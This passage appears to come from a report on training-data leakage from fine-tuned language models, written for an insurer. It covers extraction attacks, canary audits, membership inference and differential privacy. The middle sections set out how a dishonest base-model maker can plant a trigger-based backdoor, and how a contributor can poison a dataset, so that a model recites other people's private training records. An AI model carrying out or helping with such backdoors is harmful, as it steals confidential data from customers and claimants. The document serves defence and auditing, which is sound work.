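None of these experiments extracted records from a company's deployed enterprise model. Most used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and datasets whose contents the researchers knew, partly because they needed the original records to count successful extractions.

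The closest evidence from a commercial model comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on books. In some tests, the model was fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and then prompted about other authors' books. Fine-tuning increased the share of a book's text that the model reproduced by 2.5 to more than 15 times. These books were from earlier training, so the result shows that fine-tuning can make a large commercial model reproduce text it had already memorized, but not that outsiders can extract the fine-tuning data.

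There seems to be no publicly known case of an outsider recovering a company's fine-tuning records by querying its model. This is only mildly reassuring, because extraction queries can look like normal use and a company that discovered them would have little reason to announce it. For now, the insurer has good evidence that a determined person with partial records could recover some short details, but little evidence about how often anyone tries.

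### Simple protections and how each one fails

The insurer can take several precautions without changing how it trains the model. They reduce the risk but don't provide the guarantee of formal defences such as differential privacy.

Removing duplicates takes little effort and is worthwhile. In the Enron test with Qwen, the recovery rate for emails that appeared once was less than half the rate for those that appeared five times, but still 44.8 percent. Software that removes only exact copies will also miss the repetition when a claimant's injury appears in an accident report, a medical summary and a settlement letter.

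Scrubbing replaces names and other identifying details before training. Software can find phone numbers by their format, but names vary too much for simple rules to find, so Szep and colleagues combined rules with a language model and manual checks. Even a perfectly scrubbed insurance report may identify somebody through a rare disease, a date and a small town. It also contains the adjuster's reasoning, which the insurer may want to protect as much as the personal details.

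The insurer also has to scrub the version it trains on. If it trains on the originals and releases a scrubbed copy, it gives attackers the surrounding text they need to prompt the model for the removed details. *CTIGuardian* (2025) tests this situation on models fine-tuned on cyber threat reports, with an attacker who builds prompts from the text that remains after scrubbing.

Output filters block responses that match confidential text, but a filter that looks only for exact matches can miss near-verbatim copies. In the near-verbatim tests by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 2 70B could produce 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* that an exact-match test would not have counted. For 80 percent of them, the sampling method used could not have produced the exact version. Often the only difference was the spacing around a dash. A looser filter would catch more near-verbatim copies but also block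 legitimate drafts, since adjusters need the model to write claimants' names. A filter that checks responses against the original reports needs access to them, which creates another copy to protect.

Hiding token probabilities prevents the comparisons with the base model described above and makes guesses harder to check. In the Enron phone-number test, a correct number had a higher probability than a wrong one about 91 percent of the time, but the attacker recovered the numbers from text alone. Text can also reveal what kind of data a model learned from. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports 64 percent accuracy in identifying the subject area of an adapter's training data, with or without probabilities, though in only 36 training runs. An attacker can also estimate hidden probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. This is slow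 for unlikely answers, but the model has probably memorised a number that it returns nine times out of ten.

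## Leaks planted through the base model or the training set

An attacker who has tampered with the base model or the training data can set up the insurer's model to recite its training records on request, while a stranger who queries the model has to guess what might be in it. One way to do this is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a user gives a secret trigger. Most backdoor research covers triggers that produce a response the attacker chose in advance. Stealing data is harder because the model has to reproduce text the attacker has never seen.

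### A dishonest maker of the base model

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used models they had backdoored themselves to show how the maker of an open-weight model could steal data from customers who fine-tune it.

Before releasing the model, the maker trains it to follow instructions, as makers normally do, on a dataset of its own. Among the ordinary examples it mixes some that contain a secret instruction and a single word. The correct response is an instruction from the maker's dataset that starts with that word, copied exactly. If none starts with it, the correct response is an apology. Zhang and colleagues used 4,432 copying examples and 400 apologies. In some runs they added reinforcement learning, with the reward

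2 × (matching tokens at the start) / (tokens in the true instruction + tokens in the response)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a response whose first token is wrong scores 0. This extra training improved recovery from some models but not others.

The customer then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private records, which contain no trigger. After fine-tuning, the output produced by the secret instruction shifts from the maker's dataset to the customer's.

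This happens because chat models are trained on text that marks which parts come from the user and which from the assistant. If fine-tuning covers the instructions as well as the answers, the model learns to predict what the customer's users write. An outsider can't normally extract these predictions because the model writes only the assistant's part, but the backdoor makes the model use them there too. In one test, Zhang and colleagues measured the probabilities that "give" and "provide" would follow "Please". In the user's part, they were 0.30 and 0.16. In the tampered model's response to the secret instruction, they were 0.32 and 0.17, compared with 0.42 and 0.06 in an untampered model's response.

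Once the customer deploys the model, the maker needs only black-box access. The maker doesn't know how the private instructions begin, but it can guess using common opening words from public datasets. The 50 most common covered 88.5 percent of the instructions in one test dataset and 96.4 percent in the other. Zhang and colleagues dropped words that mostly produced apologies or responses that seldom repeated, because memorised text tends to recur. They sent the secret instruction 2,000 times for each word they kept, so 50 words would take 100,000 queries.

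A maker can also find out which products contain its model by training the model to give a meaningless reply to a meaningless question. Zhang and colleagues added 50 copies of such a question and reply to the hidden training. After fine-tuning, one model still gave the reply 99 percent of the time and another 81 percent, while models trained without the added copies never gave it.

### How much the maker recovered

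Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made five passes over 5,000 records, using either general instructions or a set that included financial questions. With guessed opening words, they recovered up to 76.3 percent of the private instructions exactly. When they knew every opening word and how many instructions began with it, they recovered up to 94.9 percent from the largest model. That test allowed 200 responses per record, or about a million queries.

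Some of this leakage would have happened without the tampering. On Qwen2.5-7B, prompting with the secret instruction recovered 39.6 percent of the instructions from the tampered model and 9.1 percent from an untampered one.

Using an adapter such as LoRA would not protect the insurer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average response scored 43.3 percent on the matching formula above after full fine-tuning and 40.0 percent after LoRA. Compressing the finished model to 8-bit numbers made little difference. Adding 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests also made little difference, since the attacker could discard refusals and ask again.

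The highest rates may not carry over to other settings, however. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, rebuilt the backdoor and recovered only 0.22 to 5.74 percent of instructions, even counting near-verbatim matches. They sent fewer queries, made three passes over the data instead of five, and started from models that already followed instructions. Two of their three datasets also had much longer instructions, averaging 64 and 170 tokens. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was also low on the financial data that Zhang and colleagues had used, where instructions averaged 12 tokens. An insurer whose prompts contain several paragraphs about each claim is probably less likely to lose them whole than the figure of 76.3 percent suggests.

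### Training on the answers only

The backdoor depends on whether the customer's training software is set to compute the loss on the whole record or only on the answer. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token. If the loss leaves out the instructions, training does much less to make the model memorise them, and the backdoor has little to retrieve.

When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on answers, the average matching score fell from 29.8 to 5.2 percent. An untampered model trained on whole records scored 13.4 percent. Many teams already train only on answers, but several open-source frameworks, including the version of Hugging Face's TRL used in these experiments, computed the loss on whole records by default. The insurer should check this setting before training, or ask about it if someone else runs the job.

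This protects the facts of a claim fairly well when they appear only in the prompt, but it does not protect the adjuster's reasoning, which is in the answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test a backdoor that copies answers. An attacker who recovers an instruction can also send it back to the model and get something close to the original answer.

### Detection, longer training and differential privacy

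Ordinary quality tests would not reveal the backdoor. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both with and without the backdoor, and the tampered version was slightly better at following instructions.

A suspicious customer could ask the fine-tuned model, in plain language, to repeat its training instructions. This works if the maker's trigger was also a plain request. A differently worded request then recovered 26.7 percent of the instructions, compared with 4.6 percent from an untampered model. If the maker instead used a meaningless string of characters as the trigger, the plain request recovered only 6.2 percent, while the trigger itself recovered 35.9 percent.

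Longer fine-tuning generally increased recovery, which levelled off after about seven or eight passes over the private data. Zhang and colleagues think the backdoor survives because the secret instruction looks so unlike the customer's examples that training on them hardly affects it. Each pass also strengthens the model's memory of the private records.

They also reviewed older defences against backdoors and concluded that most could not work here. Some look for triggers hidden in ordinary inputs, but this trigger is a separate instruction that the customer never sees. Others blend the suspect weights with those of a clean model trained on the same data, but the customer has no such model. Methods that make a model forget a backdoor usually require knowing the trigger.

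Differential privacy stopped the attack in a test where Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 maths problems. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit.

| Privacy limit | Accuracy on maths test | Average matching score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| ε = 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| ε = 50 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
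| ε = 16 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| ε = 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| ε = 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Training also took about one and a half times as much memory and time. Even with the loosest limit, the model lost two-thirds of its accuracy, which few customers would accept. The test covered only one model and one task, so it does not show how useful differential privacy would be for drafting claims reports. It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the privacy method and how much from the model having learned so little.

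### A dishonest contributor to the training set

An attacker can compromise the training data even if the base model has not been tampered with. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea reported on an attacker who only contributes some of the records. They focused on crowdsourced datasets, such as collections of user-submitted conversations. The insurer would face a similar risk if it hired contractors to write examples or reused conversations from a public chatbot.

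Poisoning means adding chosen records to someone else's training data to change the resulting model. Here, the attacker submits pairs of records. The first record in each pair is an ordinary question with its answer. The second has an instruction that asks for a question on some topic, and its answer is the question from the first record. A few dozen such pairs can teach the model to respond to requests for a question with questions from its training data, including questions that other people submitted.

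The attacker needs to know only the subject area. Furukawa and Oprea listed 416 topics in mathematics and programming without looking at the target data. They used older public datasets to choose five topics for the planted records, preferring topics whose questions most resembled questions on other topics. After training, they queried the model about the 416 topics and gradually dropped the less promising ones. They used a small separate model to decide which topics to keep, assuming that a question the small model predicted poorly was more likely to come from the private data than to be a generic question the trained model had made up.

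The table gives the share of other contributors' questions recovered nearly word for word, before and after the attacker planted 50 records among about 5,000 ordinary ones.

| Model | Mathematics, none planted | Mathematics, 50 planted | Maths and coding, none planted | Maths and coding, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 4.55% | 1.19% | 0.84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.31% | 2.79% | 1.90% | 5.85% |
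| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.85% | 3.15% | 1.21% | 5.97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.84% | 1.84% | 2.28% |

Recovery rose in seven of the eight settings, but by very different amounts. The definition of near-verbatim was also fairly loose, requiring only about 75 or 80 percent similarity, measured by character edits. In one output that counted as a match, the model reproduced a long programming exercise but changed one of its worked examples.

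Attackers can recover more data with more effort. With 100 planted records and ten times as many queries, recovery from Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics data reached 19.31 percent. A larger training set did not weaken the attack, as recovery from the same model with 100 planted records stayed between 6.48 and 7.51 percent when the ordinary data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 records.

On the financial instructions from the earlier backdoor study, 100 planted records increased near-verbatim recovery from the Llama and Mistral models but reduced it from both Qwen models. The attack was also weaker when the attacker could write only the user's side of a conversation and a hosted chatbot supplied the answers. In that setting, the recovery rate with 100 planted records fell from 8.44 percent to 3.49 percent for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics.

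Training only on answers also helped here. With 100 planted records, recovery from Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics fell from 6.48 to 1.70 percent, close to the 1.19 percent from an unpoisoned model trained the same way. Looser matches, which only need to share a question's meaning, still rose somewhat in all four settings Furukawa and Oprea tested.

#### Filtering out the planted records

Furukawa and Oprea tried to find 100 planted records among 5,040 ordinary ones. They used three programs that look for unusual text, applied in several ways, and a language model to judge whether each record belonged in the dataset. Five of the ten configurations found none of the planted records. The best caught 39 percent of them, and 37 percent of the records it flagged were planted. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.378, where a perfect filter would score 1.

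The filters did badly because the planted records are well written, harmless and on topic. However, each planted question appears both as an instruction and as an answer, so a simple search for these duplicates would probably catch this version of the attack. Furukawa and Oprea did not report testing such a search, and an attacker who expected it could reword one of the copies.

### What each attacker needs

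| | Dishonest maker | Dishonest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Control before fine-tuning | The base model's training | About 1 to 2% of the customer's records |
| Knowledge of the private data | Likely opening words | Subject area |
| Knowledge of the base model | Complete | None |
| Access afterwards | Text responses | Text responses |
| Possible victims | Any customer that fine-tunes the model | Others who contributed to the same dataset, and its owner |

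It is much easier for an attacker to become a contributor to the training set than the maker of the base model. 100 planted records also led to more near-verbatim recovery than the maker's backdoor in all twelve of Furukawa and Oprea's comparisons, although they designed the querying around their own method. A maker, however, can prepare one model and wait for thousands of companies to download it.

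Both attackers have to be able to query the finished model. If only the insurer's adjusters can use the drafting tool, a model maker outside the company gets nothing from the backdoor without an accomplice or a stolen login. A contractor who wrote training examples and had an account would be a more realistic threat. Logs could also help, because an attacker who sends the same strange instruction 2,000 times is easy to notice if someone reviews them.

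### How far a customer can vet a base model

The insurer can download the weights from the maker's official page and compare the file's checksum, a short value computed from its contents, with the published one. This would expose a substituted or altered file, but not a backdoor that the maker itself planted. Reading the weights would not reveal such a backdoor either, because they are billions of unlabeled numbers.

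Behavioural tests have the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found with their plain-language request. A tester can measure ordinary leakage by fine-tuning the candidate model on invented records and trying to extract them. But if a backdoor's trigger is an arbitrary string, the tester is unlikely to type it, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

In practice, the customer has to judge whether the maker is likely to be honest, and then limit what a dishonest one could gain. Training on answers only, removing identifying details from the records, and restricting access to the finished model all help, whether or not the base model has a backdoor.

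### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In the United States, the argument about trusting base models has centred on China. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the two Republican chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. They argue that a model is harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can adapt and rename it and build it into other products. They also say the models' developers increasingly answer to the Chinese government.

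Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to the House report covered in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A company that buys a finished product may not know whose base model it contains. The public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only after an independent developer identified it. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supported the House committees, arguing that companies will ignore security to save money.

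The evidence about the models' behaviour is less directly relevant. In an April letter to Airbnb, the two committees cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that politically sensitive terms made Chinese models more likely to write insecure code. They attributed this to ideological conditioning, which would make it a side effect of censorship rather than a planted means of stealing data. They inferred, rather than showed by testing, that Alibaba's Qwen must have the same weakness because the same rules apply to it. The November report says that most of the safeguards could be removed from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu for about $4,400. That matters for misuse, but open weights from any country carry the same risk.

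Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the published summaries of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describe a data-stealing backdoor in any released model, Chinese or otherwise. The report lists the inquiry's subjects as the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised copying, and how companies obtain them. It also draws on a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese developers copying American models through their answers. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, since a well-made backdoor would be very hard to find.

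Companies that use these models can fairly reply that downloading weights doesn't send data to China, because a file of weights can't transmit anything by itself. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* described the lawmakers' original worry as companies sharing large amounts of information with Chinese AI firms. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

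This reply does not cover the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues built, because the maker of the base model would collect the data just by using the customer's product. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. If Airbnb had trained it on private support records, a dishonest maker could pose as a guest and try to extract them. The insurer could use the same base model for an internal drafting tool with much less exposure.

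The technique works regardless of where a model was made. Zhang and colleagues used it as successfully on Meta's Llama as on Alibaba's Qwen. The case for treating Chinese models differently therefore depends on what their makers might want or the Chinese government might demand, and on how little an American customer could do about it afterwards. A defence contractor could reasonably refuse to use Chinese models on suspicion alone.

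The committees' 12 recommendations include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an AI bill of materials, a record of the components in an AI product. Evaluation could reveal problems like insecure code, but it would probably miss a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger. With a bill of materials, customers could at least identify which products to replace if somebody found a backdoor. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

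## Testing a model for leakage before it is released

The insurer can measure ordinary leakage from its own model, though it has little chance of finding a backdoor in somebody else's base model. It knows which reports it trained on, holds the weights, and can add records to the training data to see whether the model stores them. A canary test checks whether the model has stored secrets that the tester planted. Membership inference checks whether an attacker can tell training records from other records. Either test can prove that a model leaks, but a model that passes both may still leak.

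### A canary test, step by step

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the canary test. The insurer could run it as follows:

1. Write an invented claim with a gap for the secret, such as "Claimant Odile Farrant, settlement reference ___", and list 1,024 possible references.
2. Choose one reference at random for each of 200 invented claimants.
3. Add these claims to the training data, some of them once and others four or 16 times.
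4. Train with exactly the settings planned for the final model, because different settings can change how much a model memorises even when accuracy stays the same.
5. Give the model the text before each gap, compute the probability of all 1,024 references, and rank them from most to least probable.

The score for each canary is its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

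With 1,024 candidates, the first term is 10. A reference that ranks first has an exposure of 10 bits, one that ranks fourth has 8, one that ranks 512th has 1, and the last has 0. Someone guessing without the model would need about 512 attempts on average, while someone following the model's ranking would need only four to find a reference with an exposure of 8.

A model that was never trained on a canary would still rank the canary's secret in the top four about one time in 256. With 200 canaries, this would probably happen at least once, so the tester should also score invented claimants who were never in the training data.

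A model won't necessarily write a secret that has high exposure. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates, but the model's most probable first digit was wrong. The tester should also have the model generate text and count how often the secret appears.

Carlini and colleagues applied the test to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for their extraction method to work. But Google trained that model on billions of word sequences, so the result is weak evidence about an adapter trained for several passes over 5,000 reports.

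The canaries also have to resemble the records at risk. A model hardly memorises a code that it can copy from the prompt during training, so canaries with visible codes would make the insurer's model look safer than it is for details that appear only in the answers. Leaving the code in the prompt during the test can make the model look less safe than it is, if copying is counted as memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the code visible, hidden and replaced by another. When they replaced it, models trained on visible codes copied the replacement every time in the banking task and 91.2 percent of the time in the screenshot task.

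Mixing repetition counts, as in step 3, can also distort the result, because canaries repeated often can raise the exposure of rarer ones. A separate training run for each count would avoid this.

### True and false positives

Membership inference gives each record a score, such as how much more probable its text is under the fine-tuned model than under the base model. The attacker flags every record that scores above some threshold as a training record. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

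The area under the curve (AUC) summarises results at all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Membership can itself be sensitive. If the insurer trained only on claims it suspected of fraud, anyone who could show that a claim was in the training data would learn of the suspicion. But the attacker usually needs to have the text of the record already, so for most audits membership inference is more useful as an early warning, because it is easier than extraction and can reveal memorisation before anyone recovers a secret.

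Newer attacks have made the test more sensitive. Fine-tuning makes common insurance terms more probable in every claims report, whether or not the report was in the training data, and these large changes can hide the smaller signs of membership in an average over the whole text. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the two models over many short stretches of text and counts each stretch as one vote. Across eleven datasets, this raised the average AUC from 0.754 for the best earlier attack to 0.839. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the true positive rate rose from 5.2 to 14.6 percent. The attacker needs the probability of every token in a submitted text, which some standard serving software can return.

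How much an attacker learns from a flag depends on what share of the candidates were training records. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 claims reports and 100 of them were in the training data. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, the attacker would flag about 15 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. If half the candidates were training records, as in most experiments, about 94 percent of the flags would be correct.

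### Results for adapters

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks on adapters. The table shows the highest AUC for Llama-2 7B after three passes over the training data, with and without using the base model for comparison.

| Training data | Without the base model | With the base model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 |
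| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

The attacker in these tests had the adapter file and the base model, but did not know the training settings or the kind of data used to train the adapter. Such an attacker is more like a thief who has the insurer's adapter than an adjuster who sees only finished drafts. After ten passes, the best AUC could approach 1.

Leakage depended heavily on which layers the adapter covered. On the news data, an adapter on only some of the attention layers had an AUC of 0.597, compared with 0.765 for one on all the main layers, even though the first had the higher rank. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step, also cut the best AUC by up to 0.154 at a rate of 95 percent. There was little loss in quality, so the insurer should at least try dropout.

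A low leakage score may only mean that the tester chose a weak attack. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, trained an adapter on chat dialogues. An attack that compared it with the base model had an AUC of 0.51, almost the same as guessing. A stronger attack reached 0.86 on the same kind of adapter by comparing it with a second adapter trained the same way on other dialogues from the same collection.

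Ran and colleagues found that the base model was the better comparison, but they trained their substitute model on a different news dataset. The difference in results probably depends on how closely the attacker can match the private data. A former employee who kept some old claims reports could match the insurer's data very closely.

### When a good average hides exposed records

Suppose the insurer's model reveals five of its 5,000 claimants with certainty and nothing about the rest. The AUC would be 0.5005, which most readers of an audit would take as a pass. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, therefore warns against relying on accuracy or AUC and recommends reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1 percent.

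The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is a better measure, but it is still an average over all the records. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the five exposed claimants would raise the true positive rate only from 0.1 to about 0.2 percent. Adding more well-protected records would bring it back down without helping those five people.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured the problem on an image classifier. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of 50,000 images, so they could calculate a separate true positive rate for every image. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack's true positive rate was 4 percent overall but 99.9 percent for the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled or unusual, such as a boat on land. For the insurer, the most exposed record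 might be that of a claimant with a rare disease.

Few organisations can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues got nearly the same answer with 64 models and 500 canaries designed to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real records. For the image classifier, they used pictures with random wrong labels. The canaries must also differ from one another, or the model will learn what they have in common and memorise each one less. Training 64 adapters might cost the insurer about $20,000, at a few hundred dollars per run.

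Aerni and colleagues retested five privacy defences this way, with attacks adapted to each, and found roughly ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation had. They tested small image models, so the size of the gap may differ for language models, but an average can hide high leakage from a few records in either kind of model.

### Designing canaries that a model will memorise

Good canaries for an adapter are hard to design. Random strings of tokens stand out from the other records, but a small adapter may be unable to learn them. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (June 2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues tried canaries written by the chat version of the base model. They asked it for realistic emails from an energy company and raised the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. The emails were ordinary at low temperatures and almost gibberish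 at the highest.

They trained a rank-64 adapter for Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails with 3,000 of these canaries and kept another 3,000 as controls. They repeated this for several other kinds of canary, including real emails, random tokens and a template filled with invented personal details. High-temperature emails gave the strongest membership results at every repetition count from one to 30. Moderate temperatures worked best for reconstruction, where the attacker has 50 tokens and tries to recover the next ten.

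The best canary also depended on the adapter's size. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, a rank-4 adapter was easiest to audit with canaries generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1, a rank-16 adapter at 1.5 and a rank-64 adapter at 2. With full fine-tuning, even random tokens gave the maximum score after ten repetitions. An insurer that tested a small adapter with random strings could therefore pass a model that had memorised more natural text.

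Mitchell and colleagues summarise membership results with the number

μ = Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Guessing gives a score of 0, and a true positive rate of 75 percent at a false positive rate of 25 percent gives 1.35, which the researchers treat as a sign of concerning leakage. In one test, they added a very small amount of protective noise during training and used each canary only once. Only the AI-written canaries scored above 1.35, so an audit with any of the older types would have missed the problem.

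One recommendation is to put canaries in the training run for the final model, so that the audit covers the model the organisation will use. However, inserting 3,000 canaries ten times each replaced 6.4 percent of the training data, and repeating the strangest ones many times made the model worse at predicting ordinary emails.

Some organisations plan to keep the model secret and share only text that it generates. Mitchell and colleagues tested whether such text leaks training data by generating 100,000 emails and training a second model on them. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the second model let them identify up to 32.7 percent of canaries that had appeared ten times in the original data. An older method based on pairs of neighbouring tokens found less than 2 percent. For canaries that had appeared three times, the new method found at most 2.8 percent. Sharing only generated text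 therefore helps, but the text still needs its own audit.

### Three measurements of the same model

Tests that use the same canaries can reach different verdicts depending on which metric the tester uses. Fan, Zhuang and Li (*Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to memorise canaries, then fine-tuned it on data that did not contain them. They measured the change in loss over the first 20 tokens of each canary's answer, the change in loss over the whole secret, and the share of canaries the model reproduced exactly. A rise in loss suggests weaker memorisation.

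| Case | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, whole secret | Canaries reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text canaries, then training on screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88%, down from 100% |
| Text canaries, then training on refusals | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100%, unchanged |
| Weakly memorised image canaries, then training on screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0%, unchanged |

In the first case, the 20-token measure missed a change in the last token of the secret because that token came after those 20. In the second, it made the model appear to be forgetting the canaries, but 99 percent of the change was in the fixed wording before the secret, and the model still output every canary. The second mistake is more dangerous for the insurer, which might conclude that further training had removed memorized secrets from its model. The third case remains ambiguous because the first two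 measures give conflicting results.

A single attempt to reproduce the secret can also miss a leak. In the first case, the model produced the secret in 53 of 60 trials when it always chose the most probable token, and in 58 of 60 when it was given 16 attempts.

Fan and colleagues picked these cases from 34 settings after running them, with 20 canaries and three runs in each. Two smaller models did not reproduce all three patterns. The study shows that such disagreements can happen, but not how common they are. Its remedies take little effort regardless: measuring the whole secret separately from the surrounding text, allowing several attempts, and comparing the true secret with decoys.

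### What a defensible audit report would state

If the model selects planted secrets far more often than the controls, and the tester has ruled out copying, the model has stored them. Passing a later test does not overturn this finding, because a pass shows only that one attack failed against one set of records. Mitchell and colleagues call a low reading "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private.

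Even a test that extracts nothing can miss leaks. If a tester fails to extract any of 300 independent canaries, the true extraction rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the insurer, that would be 50 reports, assuming the canaries were as easy to extract as the real records. Guarantees that hold against every attack require limits built into the training.

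A useful audit report would therefore give enough detail for others to judge how hard the tester tried. For the insurer, it might include the following.

| Item | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact adapter, base model and training settings |
| Attacker | An adjuster who sees only text and, separately, a thief who has the adapter file |
| Prior knowledge | For example, a whole report except the injury and the settlement |
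| Budget | The number of queries and of comparison models |
| Canaries | Their design, number and repetitions, and whether the secrets were in prompts or answers |
| Error rates | True positives at fixed, low false positive rates, with the number of controls and the margin of error |
| Worst records | Results for the most exposed canaries, separate from the average |
| Extraction | How many secrets the model wrote out, and in how many attempts |

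Very low error rates are hard to measure with few controls. With the 512 outside records that Ran and colleagues used, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would amount to about half a record. With 3,000, it would amount to three records, which is still too few to estimate the rate precisely.

No technical standard or regulator seems to require a report with all of these items. The European Data Protection Board comes close in its Opinion 28/2024, which deals partly with when an AI model counts as anonymous. It tells national regulators to consider how well a developer has tested the model against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction, but it sets no error rate or pass mark. An insurer that wants such a report from a training provider will have to ask for it in the contract.

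## Mathematical limits on what a model can reveal

Training with differential privacy (DP) limits what a model can reveal under any attack, including ones not yet invented. Near access-freeness, a newer approach, restricts the finished model's answers instead. Both are backed by proofs, but neither proof covers every kind of secret an enterprise might want to keep.

### What differential privacy guarantees

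Suppose the insurer could train on all 5,000 claims reports or on all except Ms Keller's. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. Under DP, any given result must be almost as likely without her report as with it. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes O,

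P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small exception. δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A method that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0, so with δ = 0.001 it could publish about five of the insurer's reports.

ε limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a record was in the training data. If δ is 0, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. Starting from even odds, the attacker's certainty can therefore reach at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

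| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 20 | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Researchers often use ε = 8 for language models, although the guarantee alone would then let an attacker be nearly certain whether a record was in the training data. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the bound allows. For example, the backdoor that steals fine-tuning data recovered almost nothing even at ε = 100. But an organisation that chooses such a high value is relying on experiments rather than on the proof.

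The guarantee also covers anything that people later compute from the model without going back to the records. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. A thief who copies the adapter file and studies it for years is therefore still subject to the same limit.

### Training with DP-SGD

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training as follows:

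1. Pick a random batch of reports.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each report, which is the change to the weights that the report calls for.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length n is greater than a limit C, multiply it by C/n.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total.
5. Use the noisy total to update the weights.
6. Add the step to the privacy account, and stop before the total exceeds the planned ε and δ.

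For instance, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. With C = 1, clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. After clipping, no report can change the total by more than 1, and the noise hides whether any one report contributed.

Each step reveals a little more, so the privacy losses accumulate. Adding up a separate ε for each step would greatly overstate the total, so modern accounting software tracks the whole distribution of possible losses. It also allows for the attacker not knowing which reports were in each batch.

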